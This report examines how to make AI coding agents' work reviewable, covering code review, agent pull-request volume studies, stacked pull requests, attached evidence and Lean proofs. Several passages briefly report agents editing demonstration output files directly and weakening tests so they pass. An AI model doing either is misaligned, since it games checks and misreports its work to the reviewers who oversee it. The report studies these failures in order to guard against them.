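# Designing AI agents' work so that people can review it

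## Why large agent outputs are hard for people to check

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again, largely without supervision. It may produce a change to a piece of software, a set of experiments or a mathematical proof, and this output is often too long for the person responsible for it to read carefully. Reviewability is how well a reviewer with limited time can tell correct work from incorrect. Most of the evidence about it comes from software, where people reviewed each other's work in writing long before agents existed and companies keep records of those reviews.

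### How code review works

Programmers on a team share one body of code. To change it, a programmer edits a private copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edit to the shared version, with a description of what it does. The reviewer sees the edit as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. If an online shop lowers its threshold for free delivery from $50 to $40, the diff might be one removed line containing 50 and one added line containing 40. Automated tests usually run at this point. These small programs feed the code a known input, such as a $45 basket, and compare the result with the expected answer, in this case free delivery. The reviewer reads the diff and the description, leaves comments, and either approves the change or requests changes, in which case the author revises it and the reviewer looks again.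 After approval, the author can merge the change into the shared code, and customers are often using it within hours.

Even a two-line diff can take some thought. If it lowers the minimum order for free delivery from $50 to $40, a reviewer has to check whether the $40 includes tax and whether the help page still says $50. The help page isn't in the diff, so a reviewer will only catch an error there if they know the rest of the system. A change of two thousand lines raises hundreds of such questions, and reviewers are known to find a smaller share of the defects as changes grow.

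Pull requests also serve purposes other than catching mistakes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five roles: integrating code, reviewing it, recording the rationale, establishing who is accountable, and letting outsiders contribute. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) adds that teams have used review to spread knowledge of the system and to teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. Agents have made all of these purposes harder to serve. According to Baltes, agents now open millions of pull requests a month, and some open-source projects have begun to restrict or disable outside contributions. Even so, the pull request remains in some form in most of the 50 practitioner documents Baltes collected on the problem.

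### Measuring reviewability with two rates

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions, so it takes two numbers to describe how well a review works. One is how often the reviewer accepts work that is correct. The other is how often the reviewer rejects work that is incorrect. Either number alone is easy to push to 100%, by approving everything or by approving nothing. Work is reviewable to the extent that both rates stay high in the time the reviewer actually has. (Research on training models uses a formal version of the same pair, completeness and soundness, which has its place in the section on training.)

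In a hypothetical example, a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. The reviewer accepts 95% of the correct changes and catches 60% of the defective ones, so the team merges 855 correct changes and 40 defective ones, and 45 correct changes are wrongly sent back. If the reviewer tires and the catch rate falls to 40% while everything else stays the same, the team merges 60 defective changes instead of 40. Total merges also rise, from 895 to 915, so a manager who watches only throughput would see a small improvement.

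If a share *d* of *n* changes is defective and reviewers catch a share *r* of the defective ones, the number of defective changes merged is *n* × *d* × (1 − *r*). Agents raise *n* by producing more changes. They may lower *r* by making each change larger or harder to follow, or by leaving reviewers less time for each one. They may also raise or lower *d*, depending on how good their drafts are.

### How agents changed the load

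The growing number of changes is the best documented of these reasons. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The programmer Simon Willison, who republished the company's chart, describes about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9 (*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's September figure therefore looks like its busiest day, while the May figure is an average. Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the May rate, and these changes pass through a review system that Anthropic built for itself, which is discussed further in the case against designing for human reading.

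*30 to 70 PRs a Day* comes from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software and is a more typical company than Anthropic. Honeycomb's merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI's share of new code grew to at least 82.6% by June 2026. Incidents, meaning failures in the running service, grew roughly in line with the number of changes. The formula gives the same result if *n* rises while *d* and *r* hold steady, with more defects reaching customers even though the team reviews as well as before.

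Individual changes also appear to have grown. Houck, writing for DX, a company that sells measurements of developer productivity, cites figures from Meta. Over a year, the lines of code in each change merged by a person rose by 106%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%, with agents behind more than 80% of that growth. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends out about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling at Meta, and some large groups have thousands waiting. DX's own analysis across companies found that the median pull request had grown by 64%.

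*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the first figure warrants some skepticism. The second is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who does not understand a change is unlikely to catch its problems.

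### Too much code, or worse drafts

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the most careful study of the question, complicates the obvious conclusion that reviewers have too much to read and that agents should hand over their work in smaller pieces. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The August version covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and items in Jira (a program for tracking tasks), at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

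Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare changes in a firm's numbers after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. Anything that affects the whole industry shows up in both groups and cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption on the grounds that the security checks, legal approval and small pilots involved in procurement take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with how fast the firm is growing. The Meta and DX figures are not based on a comparison of this kind.

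The study separates coding agents from the earlier assistants that suggested code as a programmer typed. The assistants had small effects, and only a 9% rise in commits (saved increments of code) was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the firms did not finish significantly more tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. The tasks did not seem to have become bigger either, based on a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

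They conclude that review absorbed the extra code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, gives the August paper's review figures. A November 14 revision extended the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports the revision's results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

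| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time (November: submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

The August version found that the share of pull requests in which the reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled, rising by 0.12 from a base of 0.13 to about one in four. It also reports that the size of pull requests did not change significantly. The totals are consistent with this, since 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests is only about 6% more lines in each. The November totals give the same 6%.

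If pull requests stayed about the same size, length does not explain why reviewers sent more of them back. A longer queue would explain longer waits, but not obviously why a larger share needs repair, since hurried reviewers might be expected to let more through. In the November data, pull requests waited longer for review to begin, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Pipeline Mag takes all this as a sign that agents submit worse drafts than people did. Chen and Stratton do not measure draft quality directly, but their model allows for it, and in that model a bottleneck caused by quality eases only when the technology improves.

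The two rates help show what else could be going on. If a request for changes counts as a rejection, the reviewer in the invented example rejects 105 of 1,000 changes, of which 60 are defective and 45 are correct. For that number to double with the reviewer unchanged, the defective share would have to rise from 10% to about 29%. Better detection alone could not double it, because a reviewer who caught all 100 defects would still reject only 145 changes. A fussier reviewer could double it by rejecting one correct change in six instead of one in twenty. There is some evidence of fussiness, or at least of stricter rules. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. That is a single interview, but the published averages can't distinguish stricter rules from poorer drafts, and both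 may contribute.

Other studies have produced mixed results. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes them to wider changes in the field. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. Part of the speed may come from the kinds of tasks people give agents. These results do not refute Chen and Stratton, who measured all of a firm's reviewing once agents were in use, but they make it unsafe to assume that review slows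 down everywhere.

There is more agreement on the gap between code and finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 working paper on more than 100,000 developers, found that successive generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

How much smaller changes help depends on whether the main problem is their size or the quality of the agent's drafts. Consider again the tired reviewer who catches 40% of 100 defective changes. Suppose that splitting the work into smaller pieces restores the catch rate to 60%. Merged defects fall from 60 to 40, a worthwhile improvement, but the same 100 bad drafts still arrive, and the reviewer now sends back 60 of them, each of which needs fixing and another review. Suppose instead that the agent makes half as many mistakes and the reviewer stays tired. Then 30 defects get through and only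 20 go back. If poor drafts are the main problem, smaller changes will help reviewers catch defects but won't stop the agent from producing them. If size is the main problem, as the Meta and DX figures suggest it may be in some companies, splitting the work will help much more.

Reviewers seem to be coping for now, but with more work. The November revision found that labor spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. After reading it, Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim that most teams were approving agents' work without really reading it. The revision has no data on outages, however, and the firms it covers, which pay for engineering analytics, may be more disciplined than most. Teams will also be under pressure to review faster. In the paper's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace and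 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that a team can speed up review either by making changes easier to understand or simply by approving more of them, and that time to approval can't distinguish the two because it falls either way.

Engineers and researchers have proposed five ways to make an agent's work easier to check. The agent can divide a large change into small ones that a reviewer reads in order. It can attach tests, a written rationale or a proof, so that the reviewer has evidence to examine as well as code. For experiments, it can keep a log that includes failed attempts and is complete enough for an auditor to follow. It can stop at set points until a person approves the next step. Finally, developers can train the model to produce answers that a person or a weaker model can verify. Critics of these approaches reply that people cannot read fast enough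 to keep up, however the work is arranged, and that engineers should design for automatic checking and limits on the damage a bad change can do.

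## Splitting the work into small changes reviewed in order

One way to make a large piece of work reviewable is to hand it over in parts. Programmers at Google and Facebook split up their work for human reviewers long before agents existed, and much of the current advice about agents repeats theirs.

Google's *Small CLs*, part of the company's published guidance for engineers, allows reviewers to reject a change solely because it is too large. (A CL, or changelist, is one proposed change.) Google sets no fixed limit, but considers 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Engineers tend to underestimate how much they are asking of a reviewer, because they have worked on the change from the start and the reviewer often has no context. Google advises them to make changes smaller than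 seems necessary, since "reviewers rarely complain about getting CLs that are too small."

Phorge's *Writing Reviewable Code* describes the strategy that Facebook used. Phorge is the successor to Phabricator, the review software that Facebook's engineers built. The document says each commit should be "as small as possible, but no smaller", because the difficulty of understanding a change often grows faster than its length. Ten 200-line changes that each do one thing are often far easier to follow than one 2,000-line change that does all ten things.

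Splitting work into small, ordered changes can leave a reviewer with fewer interactions to consider. As a rough count, ten edits that might all affect one another make 45 pairs, but if each edit depends only on the one before it, there are nine. This reduction holds only if the other 36 pairs don't interact, and the reviewer mostly has to take the author's word for that.

Phorge also compares a large feature to a house. An inspector is more likely to notice a cardboard frame when looking at the frame alone than when looking at the finished house. Similarly, a reviewer is more likely to notice a bad structural decision in its own small change than among 5,000 lines of code, and the decision is easier to correct before other code is built on it.

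### From Phabricator to GitHub

Working in small changes would be slow if the author had to wait for approval of each one before starting the next. Waiting was the original complaint at Facebook. Evan Priestley recalls in *Phabricator Project History* that the company's engineers reviewed code by email in 2007, and that this seemed to take up a lot of time. He and Luke Shepard wrote the first version of a replacement in one night at a company hackathon. It grew into Phabricator, which became open source in 2011.

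Programmers can avoid waiting for each review by starting the second change on top of the first while the first is still in review, then the third on top of the second. They call the result a stack. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, people long needed outside tools for this, such as Graphite. InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs* (2026) reports that GitHub began a private test of its own version on April 13, 2026. GitHub opened it to the public on July 30.

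GitHub presents stacks largely as a response to coding agents. In a testimonial that GitHub chose to print in *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), Andy Merryman, the chief technology officer of TED, reports that AI had made pull requests so large that reviewers were struggling, and that stacks made reviews faster and more accurate. The launch material also cited an analysis of 1.5 million pull requests that found 40% fewer defects in those of 200 to 400 lines than in larger ones. But easy tasks tend to produce both short changes and few defects, so we can't infer from this what happens when someone splits a hard task. Experiments on splitting can show that, and this report discusses them later with the other evidence on finding errors.

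### How a stack works

The author chooses a base, usually the main branch, which is the shared version of the code. The lowest pull request contains the part of the feature that works without the rest. Each pull request above it contains whatever depends directly on the one below. GitHub shows each pull request's diff against the one below it, so the reviewer of the third sees only what the third adds.

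According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, every layer must meet the merge requirements of the stack's base branch. If the main branch requires two approvals and passing tests, a layer in the middle of the stack needs them too. A layer can merge only when every layer below it also meets its requirements. The team can merge the lower layers early and leave the upper ones open.

GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* uses the example of an online shop with a mock assistant that replies with random lines and product data scattered through the code. A developer asks an agent to add product search and minutes later has one pull request with 1,721 changed lines and an unhelpful description. The reviewer puts it off. The stacked version splits the work into four layers.

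| Layer | What it adds | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | A product catalog, with starting data and code for looking products up | Are the data types correct? Does the code validate the data? Is the lookup safe? |
| 2. API (how other parts of the program request a search) | An address that accepts a search and returns products | Does it validate the input? Is the format of the response stable? Does it handle errors and empty results, or leave them to the layers above? |
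| 3. Chat | A connection from the assistant to the API | Does every answer trace back to a real response? What happens if the API fails or returns nothing? |
| 4. Interface | Product cards that cite the items found | Does every citation link to a real product? Do the loading, empty and error screens all exist? |

GitHub advises reviewers to read the layers from the top down, then review them from the bottom up. The reviewer first opens layer four to learn that the goal is to show product cards in the chat, then starts checking at layer one. Different people can also review different layers. The same agent writes layers three and four, but GitHub keeps them separate so that whoever owns the interface doesn't have to check the flow of data.

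Splitting a 1,721-line change into four layers leaves an average of about 430 lines in each, still more than four times the size that Google calls reasonable. Much of the benefit must therefore come from dividing up the questions a reviewer has to answer. A reviewer of the single large diff has to think of all ten questions and keep them in mind throughout, while the reviewer of layer four has two.

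Dividing the questions among people can let a problem through, because each reviewer may assume that another layer handles it. Suppose a search finds nothing and the API returns an empty list. The API's reviewer assumes that the chat will deal with it, while the chat's reviewer assumes that the API would have sent an error. Both approve, and the customer gets a blank reply. A test of the whole feature could catch this, and the agent in GitHub's example does run browser tests on the top two layers, but someone still has to think of testing a search for a product that doesn't exist.

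### When a lower layer changes

In the example, GitHub's automated reviewer finds two problems in layer one, and the human reviewer agrees that both need fixing. The data agent corrects them in that layer. Layers two, three and four are still based on the old version, so GitHub blocks the stack from merging until someone rebases it. Rebasing means reapplying layer two's edits on top of the corrected layer one, then layer three's on top of the new layer two, and so on. One command does this for the whole stack, though a person or agent has to resolve any conflicting edits. The checks then run again on every layer.

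A rebase without conflicts shows only that the edits can still be applied. If a correction to an earlier layer made the catalog store prices in cents instead of dollars, layer four might reapply without conflicts and show a $20 mug at $2,000. Tests may catch that, but an approval given to layer four before the correction is now weaker evidence that the layer is correct.

Before tools automated the process, authors repeated it by hand for each layer. InfoQ quotes the developer Alan West, who puts the practical limit at three or four pull requests, because past that point the work of tracking dependencies outweighs the benefit of easier review. InfoQ also reports a more basic objection from the online discussion of GitHub's launch, that independent changes can be ordinary separate pull requests and it makes no sense to review dependent ones separately. The second claim is too strong, because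 the reviewer of the chat layer needs to know what the API returns but not how the catalog stores its data. It holds when neither part can be judged, or even run, without the other.

### Small and single-purpose

A tangled change mixes several unrelated purposes, and even a very short change can be tangled. If a two-line diff lowers a shop's free-delivery threshold and also changes how the shop rounds sales tax, a reviewer who reads the title "Lower free delivery to $40" may overlook the second line. The developers of Mercurial, a program for tracking versions of code, compare a tangled change to an experiment that alters several variables at once, where it is hard to tell which variable caused a failure.

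A large change can also be easy to review if it does the same thing everywhere. Phorge gives the example of a 300-line change that converts tabs to spaces and a separate 30-line change that adds a feature. A reviewer can get through the first quickly and concentrate on the second, but a single 330-line change would hide the 30 lines that matter. Google makes a similar allowance for refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what it does and can be focused even when it touches dozens of files.

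Parts of the work that serve the same purpose should also stay together. Google wants tests in the same change as the code they test. GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* gives a sample plan for adding user logins to an app that puts all the tests in a separate fourth layer. This makes the lower three layers shorter, but their reviewers have to judge the code without its tests.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejection. As a rough test, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends that reviewers who can't describe a pull request's purpose in one sentence ask for a smaller one.

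### Getting a split from an agent

Developers can plan the layers before the agent writes any code. In GitHub's tutorial, the developer asks the agent to propose a stack, checks for layers that are too large or depend on something above them, and then tells the agent to build only the bottom layer. The developer reviews that layer before the agent continues. Some well-known programmers work similarly, according to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). Armin Ronacher and Mitchell Hashimoto describe cutting tasks into reviewable pieces in advance. Peter Steinberger thinks in terms of blast radius, meaning how much breaks if a change is wrong, and warns that doing several large tasks at once makes isolated commits impossible and starting over much harder.

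Planning lets a person reject a bad foundation before the agent builds on it. But it requires someone to know roughly what the finished feature will look like and to be available while the agent works. If the agent discovers at the third layer that the data model was wrong, the plan has to change. The order that suits a reviewer may also differ from the natural order of development. Avery Pennarun's argument on this point belongs with the discussion of drawbacks.

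Another approach is to cap the size of each change. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, advises keeping changes under 500 lines, including tests. According to InfoQ, developer Joe Buza tells agents to keep each layer under 200. At Bloomberg, the agent in *Pomona* (2026) aims for about 10. Ten lines is feasible because the agent makes small improvements to existing code and keeps a list of remaining tasks alongside the code. When it finishes a task, it deletes the entry and adds any follow-up work to the list for another day.

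A limit on the number of lines in a change is easy to state and anyone can check it, but it doesn't take the change's purpose into account. Phorge points out that splitting a 1,000-line change at random into ten 100-line pieces would make it harder to understand. If the limit counts lines of tests, it also gives the author a reason to write fewer tests. Rootly, which makes incident-management software, dropped its own size rule for reasons that are part of the case against designing work for people to read.

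The last approach is to let the agent build the whole feature and then split it into small changes. The agent can explore and backtrack freely, and the finished code stays exactly as it was when it passed its tests. However, reviewers can't check the first change before the agent builds on it, because the later changes are already written when review begins.

Dividing finished code is also difficult because some edits only work together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with a list of available storage systems and a setting that selects one of them. An agent replaces "local" with "sqlite" in both places. If either edit is committed before the other, the setting selects a system that isn't on the list and the program crashes, so both edits have to go into one commit.

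Jiang and colleagues took 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6, typically adding about 350 lines, and divided them with five methods. For four of the methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting sequences had at least one step at which the program's tests could not load. The method that made the smallest pieces, about 30 per patch, had the highest failure rate. The fifth method, their own, applies the pieces one by one. If a step fails, it tries a new order, then has the agent regroup the edits, and finally merges neighboring pieces until the code runs. This method took under five minutes per patch and produced a median of eight pieces. All 131 of its sequences ran at every step, though code that runs can still give wrong answers.

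Pieces that apply cleanly in order may still not make sense as separate changes. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) took 800 runs of consecutive commits from ten Python projects, combined each run into a single diff, and asked agents to split it again. The agents' pieces almost always applied cleanly in order, but they only partly matched the developers' original commits. The four agent setups scored from 0.29 to 0.46 on a measure of how often the two groupings agree on whether to keep a pair of edits together or apart, where 1 is full agreement and about 0 is chance.

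Developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic expectation. Newer models may also score higher than those tested. But some of the shortfall came from recognizable mistakes, such as grouping unrelated edits because they were in the same file. If an agent mistakenly puts a change in behavior in a layer labeled as refactoring, a reviewer who skims that layer could miss it.

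### Rules on the size of AI-assisted contributions

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, and volunteers often do the reviewing. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 projects' AI policies and counted 188 measures, of ten kinds, against low-quality AI contributions. None of the ten kinds was a limit on the number of lines in a pull request, and only three measures limited how many pull requests a person could open. Another 91 were warnings that maintainers would close poor pull requests with little or no review.

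When policies do give line counts, they often use them for something other than limiting the size of a change. The game engine Godot presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial, and uses that threshold to define "substantial" AI-written code. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor unrelated to the stacking company, lets contributors manually paste in snippets of under 40 lines from AI chat tools. This limits how people use AI more than how much they submit.

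More projects rely on prior agreement or on judgment. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complains of unsolicited thousand-line AI pull requests and requires approval before anyone submits a significant change. Rust's rule, which Baltes quotes, begins with "pre-arranged" and lets reviewers close pull requests that break it "no questions asked." *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Transformers project, which wants AI-assisted work to be "coordinated, scoped, and verified" so that reviewing stays manageable.

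Limits on the number of open pull requests can discourage splitting. Kilo Code, a coding agent project, asks contributors to have no more than three open at a time, so the four-layer search feature would break its rule, but the original 1,721-line version would not. GitHub now lets projects cap open pull requests from outsiders. GitHub's stacks also require every layer to be in the same repository, but outsiders normally work in their own copies. In practice, stacks are for people the project already trusts, and a newcomer with a large feature has to send the parts one after another.

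LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, wrote its policy in response to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, as its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains. The policy sets no line limit, but it says new contributors should start with small changes that they fully understand. Every contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM calls a change that fails this test "extractive", and its author can fix it by making it smaller, simpler or more useful. Maintainers decide case by case because LLVM considers these factors impossible to weigh objectively. One of its examples of a worthwhile contribution is a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimizations preserve a program's behavior.

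## Attaching tests, reasons and proofs to the work

Reviewers have to work out whether even a small change is correct. Many programmers think that whoever submits a change, with or without an agent's help, should give the reviewer evidence that it works. Checking that evidence is usually quicker than reconstructing what the author did.

Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, calls it rude to drop a giant untested pull request on colleagues, because it shifts the real work onto them. He says developers must first run the code by hand and see that it works, then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. The pull request should include a record of the manual test, such as commands pasted with their output or a screen recording. Willison wants coding agents to follow the same steps.

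Richard (2026), in *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, says developers skipped collecting this evidence for years because matching screenshots and repeating measurements took time, whereas an agent does it all in a few minutes. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now routinely gives the agent a check it can run, such as tests or comparing a screenshot with the design, and asks it to show the output before anyone else looks at the work (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

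Some people also expect the submitter to understand the change. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, expects developers to know which behaviors and public interfaces an agent's change alters and what could go wrong, though not every line the agent wrote. LLVM similarly advises newcomers to start with changes they fully understand. In a short post, androo sy describes a codebase where the agent quizzes the submitter about the code and doesn't file the pull request if they fail. The quiz tests understanding more directly than a promise would, although the submitter could ask another agent for the answers.

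These standards are hard to keep up. Willison (2026) had always distinguished vibe coding, a casual style, from responsible work with agents. In May 2026 he described a "disturbing realization" that the two had started to merge in his own projects.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The earlier example of a shop that lowers its free-delivery threshold from $50 to $40 roughly shows how much each kind of evidence covers.

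| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test with a $45 basket that fails before the change and passes after it | The change makes delivery free for that basket | Does a basket of exactly $40 qualify? Does the $40 include tax? |
| Pasted test output | The tests ran and gave this result, if the output is genuine | Did they run on the version under review? |
| A screenshot of the checkout | The page displays "Free delivery" | Does the shop charge the customer's card for delivery anyway? |
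| A written rationale | Why the shop wants a $40 threshold | Does the code do what the rationale describes? |
| A rollback plan | How to restore the $50 threshold | Has anyone tried the plan? What happens to orders placed in the meantime? |

A test is much more useful if it fails without the change. A test with a $60 basket would pass even if the agent had changed nothing, because that basket qualifies under either threshold. Willison often tells agents to write the test first, watch it fail, and only then write the code. One of Richard's pull requests includes a note that nobody ran its new tests against the old code, so a reviewer knows not to assume that the tests would have detected the bug.

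Even a test that fails first covers only the cases that somebody thought of. The $45 basket gives the same result whether the code requires "at least $40" or "more than $40". *Reasonable Doubt* (2026), a software tester's blog, points out that Willison gives no advice on finding such edge cases and merely notes that the skill is a sign of a senior engineer. A test also can't expose a misunderstanding that it shares with the code. If the agent wrongly believes that the $40 includes tax, it will probably write both the code and the test that way, and they will agree. (Agents sometimes weaken tests to make them pass, which a later section covers.)

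When an agent pastes in a command's output, a reviewer can't be sure the command really produced it. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) presents a small tool, Showboat, that runs the agent's commands and writes the results straight into a demonstration document. But the document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has caught agents editing it directly, so some of the output might not reflect anything that happened. A reviewer who doubts a result can have Showboat rerun the commands and compare the output. For tests, the project's own servers can usually do the rerun on the exact version under review.

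The evidence also has to suit the claim. In Richard's words, "A screenshot proves a layout and nothing about speed." For a redesigned page, he has agents show the page before and after at the same size and crop, with a video if something moves. For a bug, they give the old and new versions the same input and copy out both results. One of his fixes was for an assistant on the website of Nuxt, a web framework. The assistant couldn't read long text that users pasted in, so the pull request showed both versions' answers to the same question about the same paste. The comparison also revealed that the old version had labeled the paste as the wrong type of file, a second bug that reviewers wouldn't have seen if the pull request had only said that the assistant could now read pastes.

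Richard wants claims about speed or cost backed by measuring the same workload on both versions more than once. He once moved the assistant to a cheaper model that was, according to the pull request, 2.6 times faster and 12 times cheaper at the same quality, based on six typical questions. Six questions are enough to show a twelvefold difference in cost but not a small loss of quality. If the cheaper model answered one question in twenty badly, it would still answer all of six randomly chosen questions well about 74% of the time.

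A rollback plan helps when the other evidence turns out to be wrong. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* describes a template that requires every pull request to explain how to undo it safely, including any repairs to data. The template also asks whether the author tested both applying and reversing any database changes. Rootly considers the plan the most useful part of the template, because without it someone might have to work out how to reverse a change from its diff at two in the morning. The plan limits the damage from a bad change but doesn't make the change more likely to be correct, and it can't undo some effects, such as an email that customers have already read.

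### Who should write the rationale

A rationale matters even though a reviewer can't run it as they would a test. The code alone may not show what the author was trying to achieve, and a reviewer needs to know the goal to notice when the code does something else. Teams disagree about whether the agent should write the rationale.

Rootly tells its AI assistants not to fill in the "Why" and "What" sections. The person who prompted the agent writes them, because that person knows the business reason for the change and why it is happening now. *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, from the web framework company Laravel, adds that writing the description makes developers check their own understanding. If they need the agent to explain the change to them, they should spend more time on the change. Otherwise they can easily adopt the agent's confidence, especially when it wrote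 both the code and the argument that the code is correct.

Laravel illustrates this with a change that stops users from deleting a workspace while it still has active deployments. In the typical agent's description, which Laravel admits to exaggerating slightly, the agent lists seven edits, explains the implementation, reports the tests and declares the change fully backward compatible. A reviewer will see the edits in the diff and has to check the compatibility anyway. In the human version, the author explains in a few sentences that deleting a workspace currently leaves its deployments broken. The author considered cleaning them up automatically but thought it safer to make users remove them first, and would like a second opinion on the choice of error code. This shows the reviewer which decision to question and where to start.

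In a July post that Willison (2026) quotes, the engineer Kenton Varda banned a team from using AI-written change descriptions. Varda found them "worse than useless" for review because they repeated details obvious from the code and left out the change's broader purpose.

Rootly's argument about missing context is weaker when the reason is already written down. WSBC Technical Blog's *WHY we need pull request descriptions, and HOW to craft them* accepts that an agent may be able to infer the purpose from the work item that prompted the change, but considers this hard to do consistently. Laravel's argument about understanding holds either way. However, the agent may know things the person doesn't, such as which approaches it tried and abandoned, so there is a case for keeping some of its account.

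*Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;* (Willison, 2026) offers a compromise. Willison finds agents' descriptions accurate and thorough but far too long, so he opens with a short explanation and collapses the agent's full text under a heading with the model's name. He sometimes takes the opening from the agent's text, but he promises readers that a person judged it worth their time. This gives reviewers less to read but loses some of the benefit that Laravel wants, because picking out a good sentence requires less understanding than writing one.

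Richard lets the agent write the description but starts it with a line stating who did what. He might write that an agent made the change following his specification and that he "has not reviewed it yet." A reviewer then knows that no person has looked at the code, so they can read it more carefully.

### What a proof checker does

Unlike a test, which covers particular inputs, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and a computer can check the proof. Lean is the most popular tool for this among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

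Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define "even" as twice some whole number, state the claim and write the proof. The two numbers are 2*j* and 2*k*, so their sum is 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is twice the whole number *j* + *k*. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. If the author wrote *j* − *k* by mistake in the last step, the kernel would reject the proof.

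People can know that the proof holds without following the argument, whether it came from a professor or from an agent that tried ten thousand ideas. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as relieving a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers can't personally verify everything they rely on. This is about as far as reviewers can go in checking evidence instead of reconstructing the work.

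A few shortcuts can undermine the guarantee. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, makes Lean accept everything that depends on it. An author can also add new axioms, or use commands that hand part of the checking to the compiler, which adds to the code people have to trust. A reviewer can search for all of these without understanding the mathematics.

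The reviewer also has to run the check, and the largest proofs require more computing power than a laptop has. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first computer ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

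The kernel establishes that the proof proves the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement says what was meant, and it is possible to get this wrong in a very short program. Suppose a shop wants to list its prices from lowest to highest, and an agent produces this:

```
def sortPrices (prices : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem output_is_sorted (prices : List Nat) :
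    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sortPrices prices) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that ignores the prices and returns an empty list. The theorem is that, whatever prices go in, no price in the output is higher than one that comes after it. This is true because an empty list has no prices to be out of order. The proof is valid, but the shop's page would be blank. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same prices as the input. A reviewer who knows what the shop wants can spot the omission in the theorem's statement without reading the proof.

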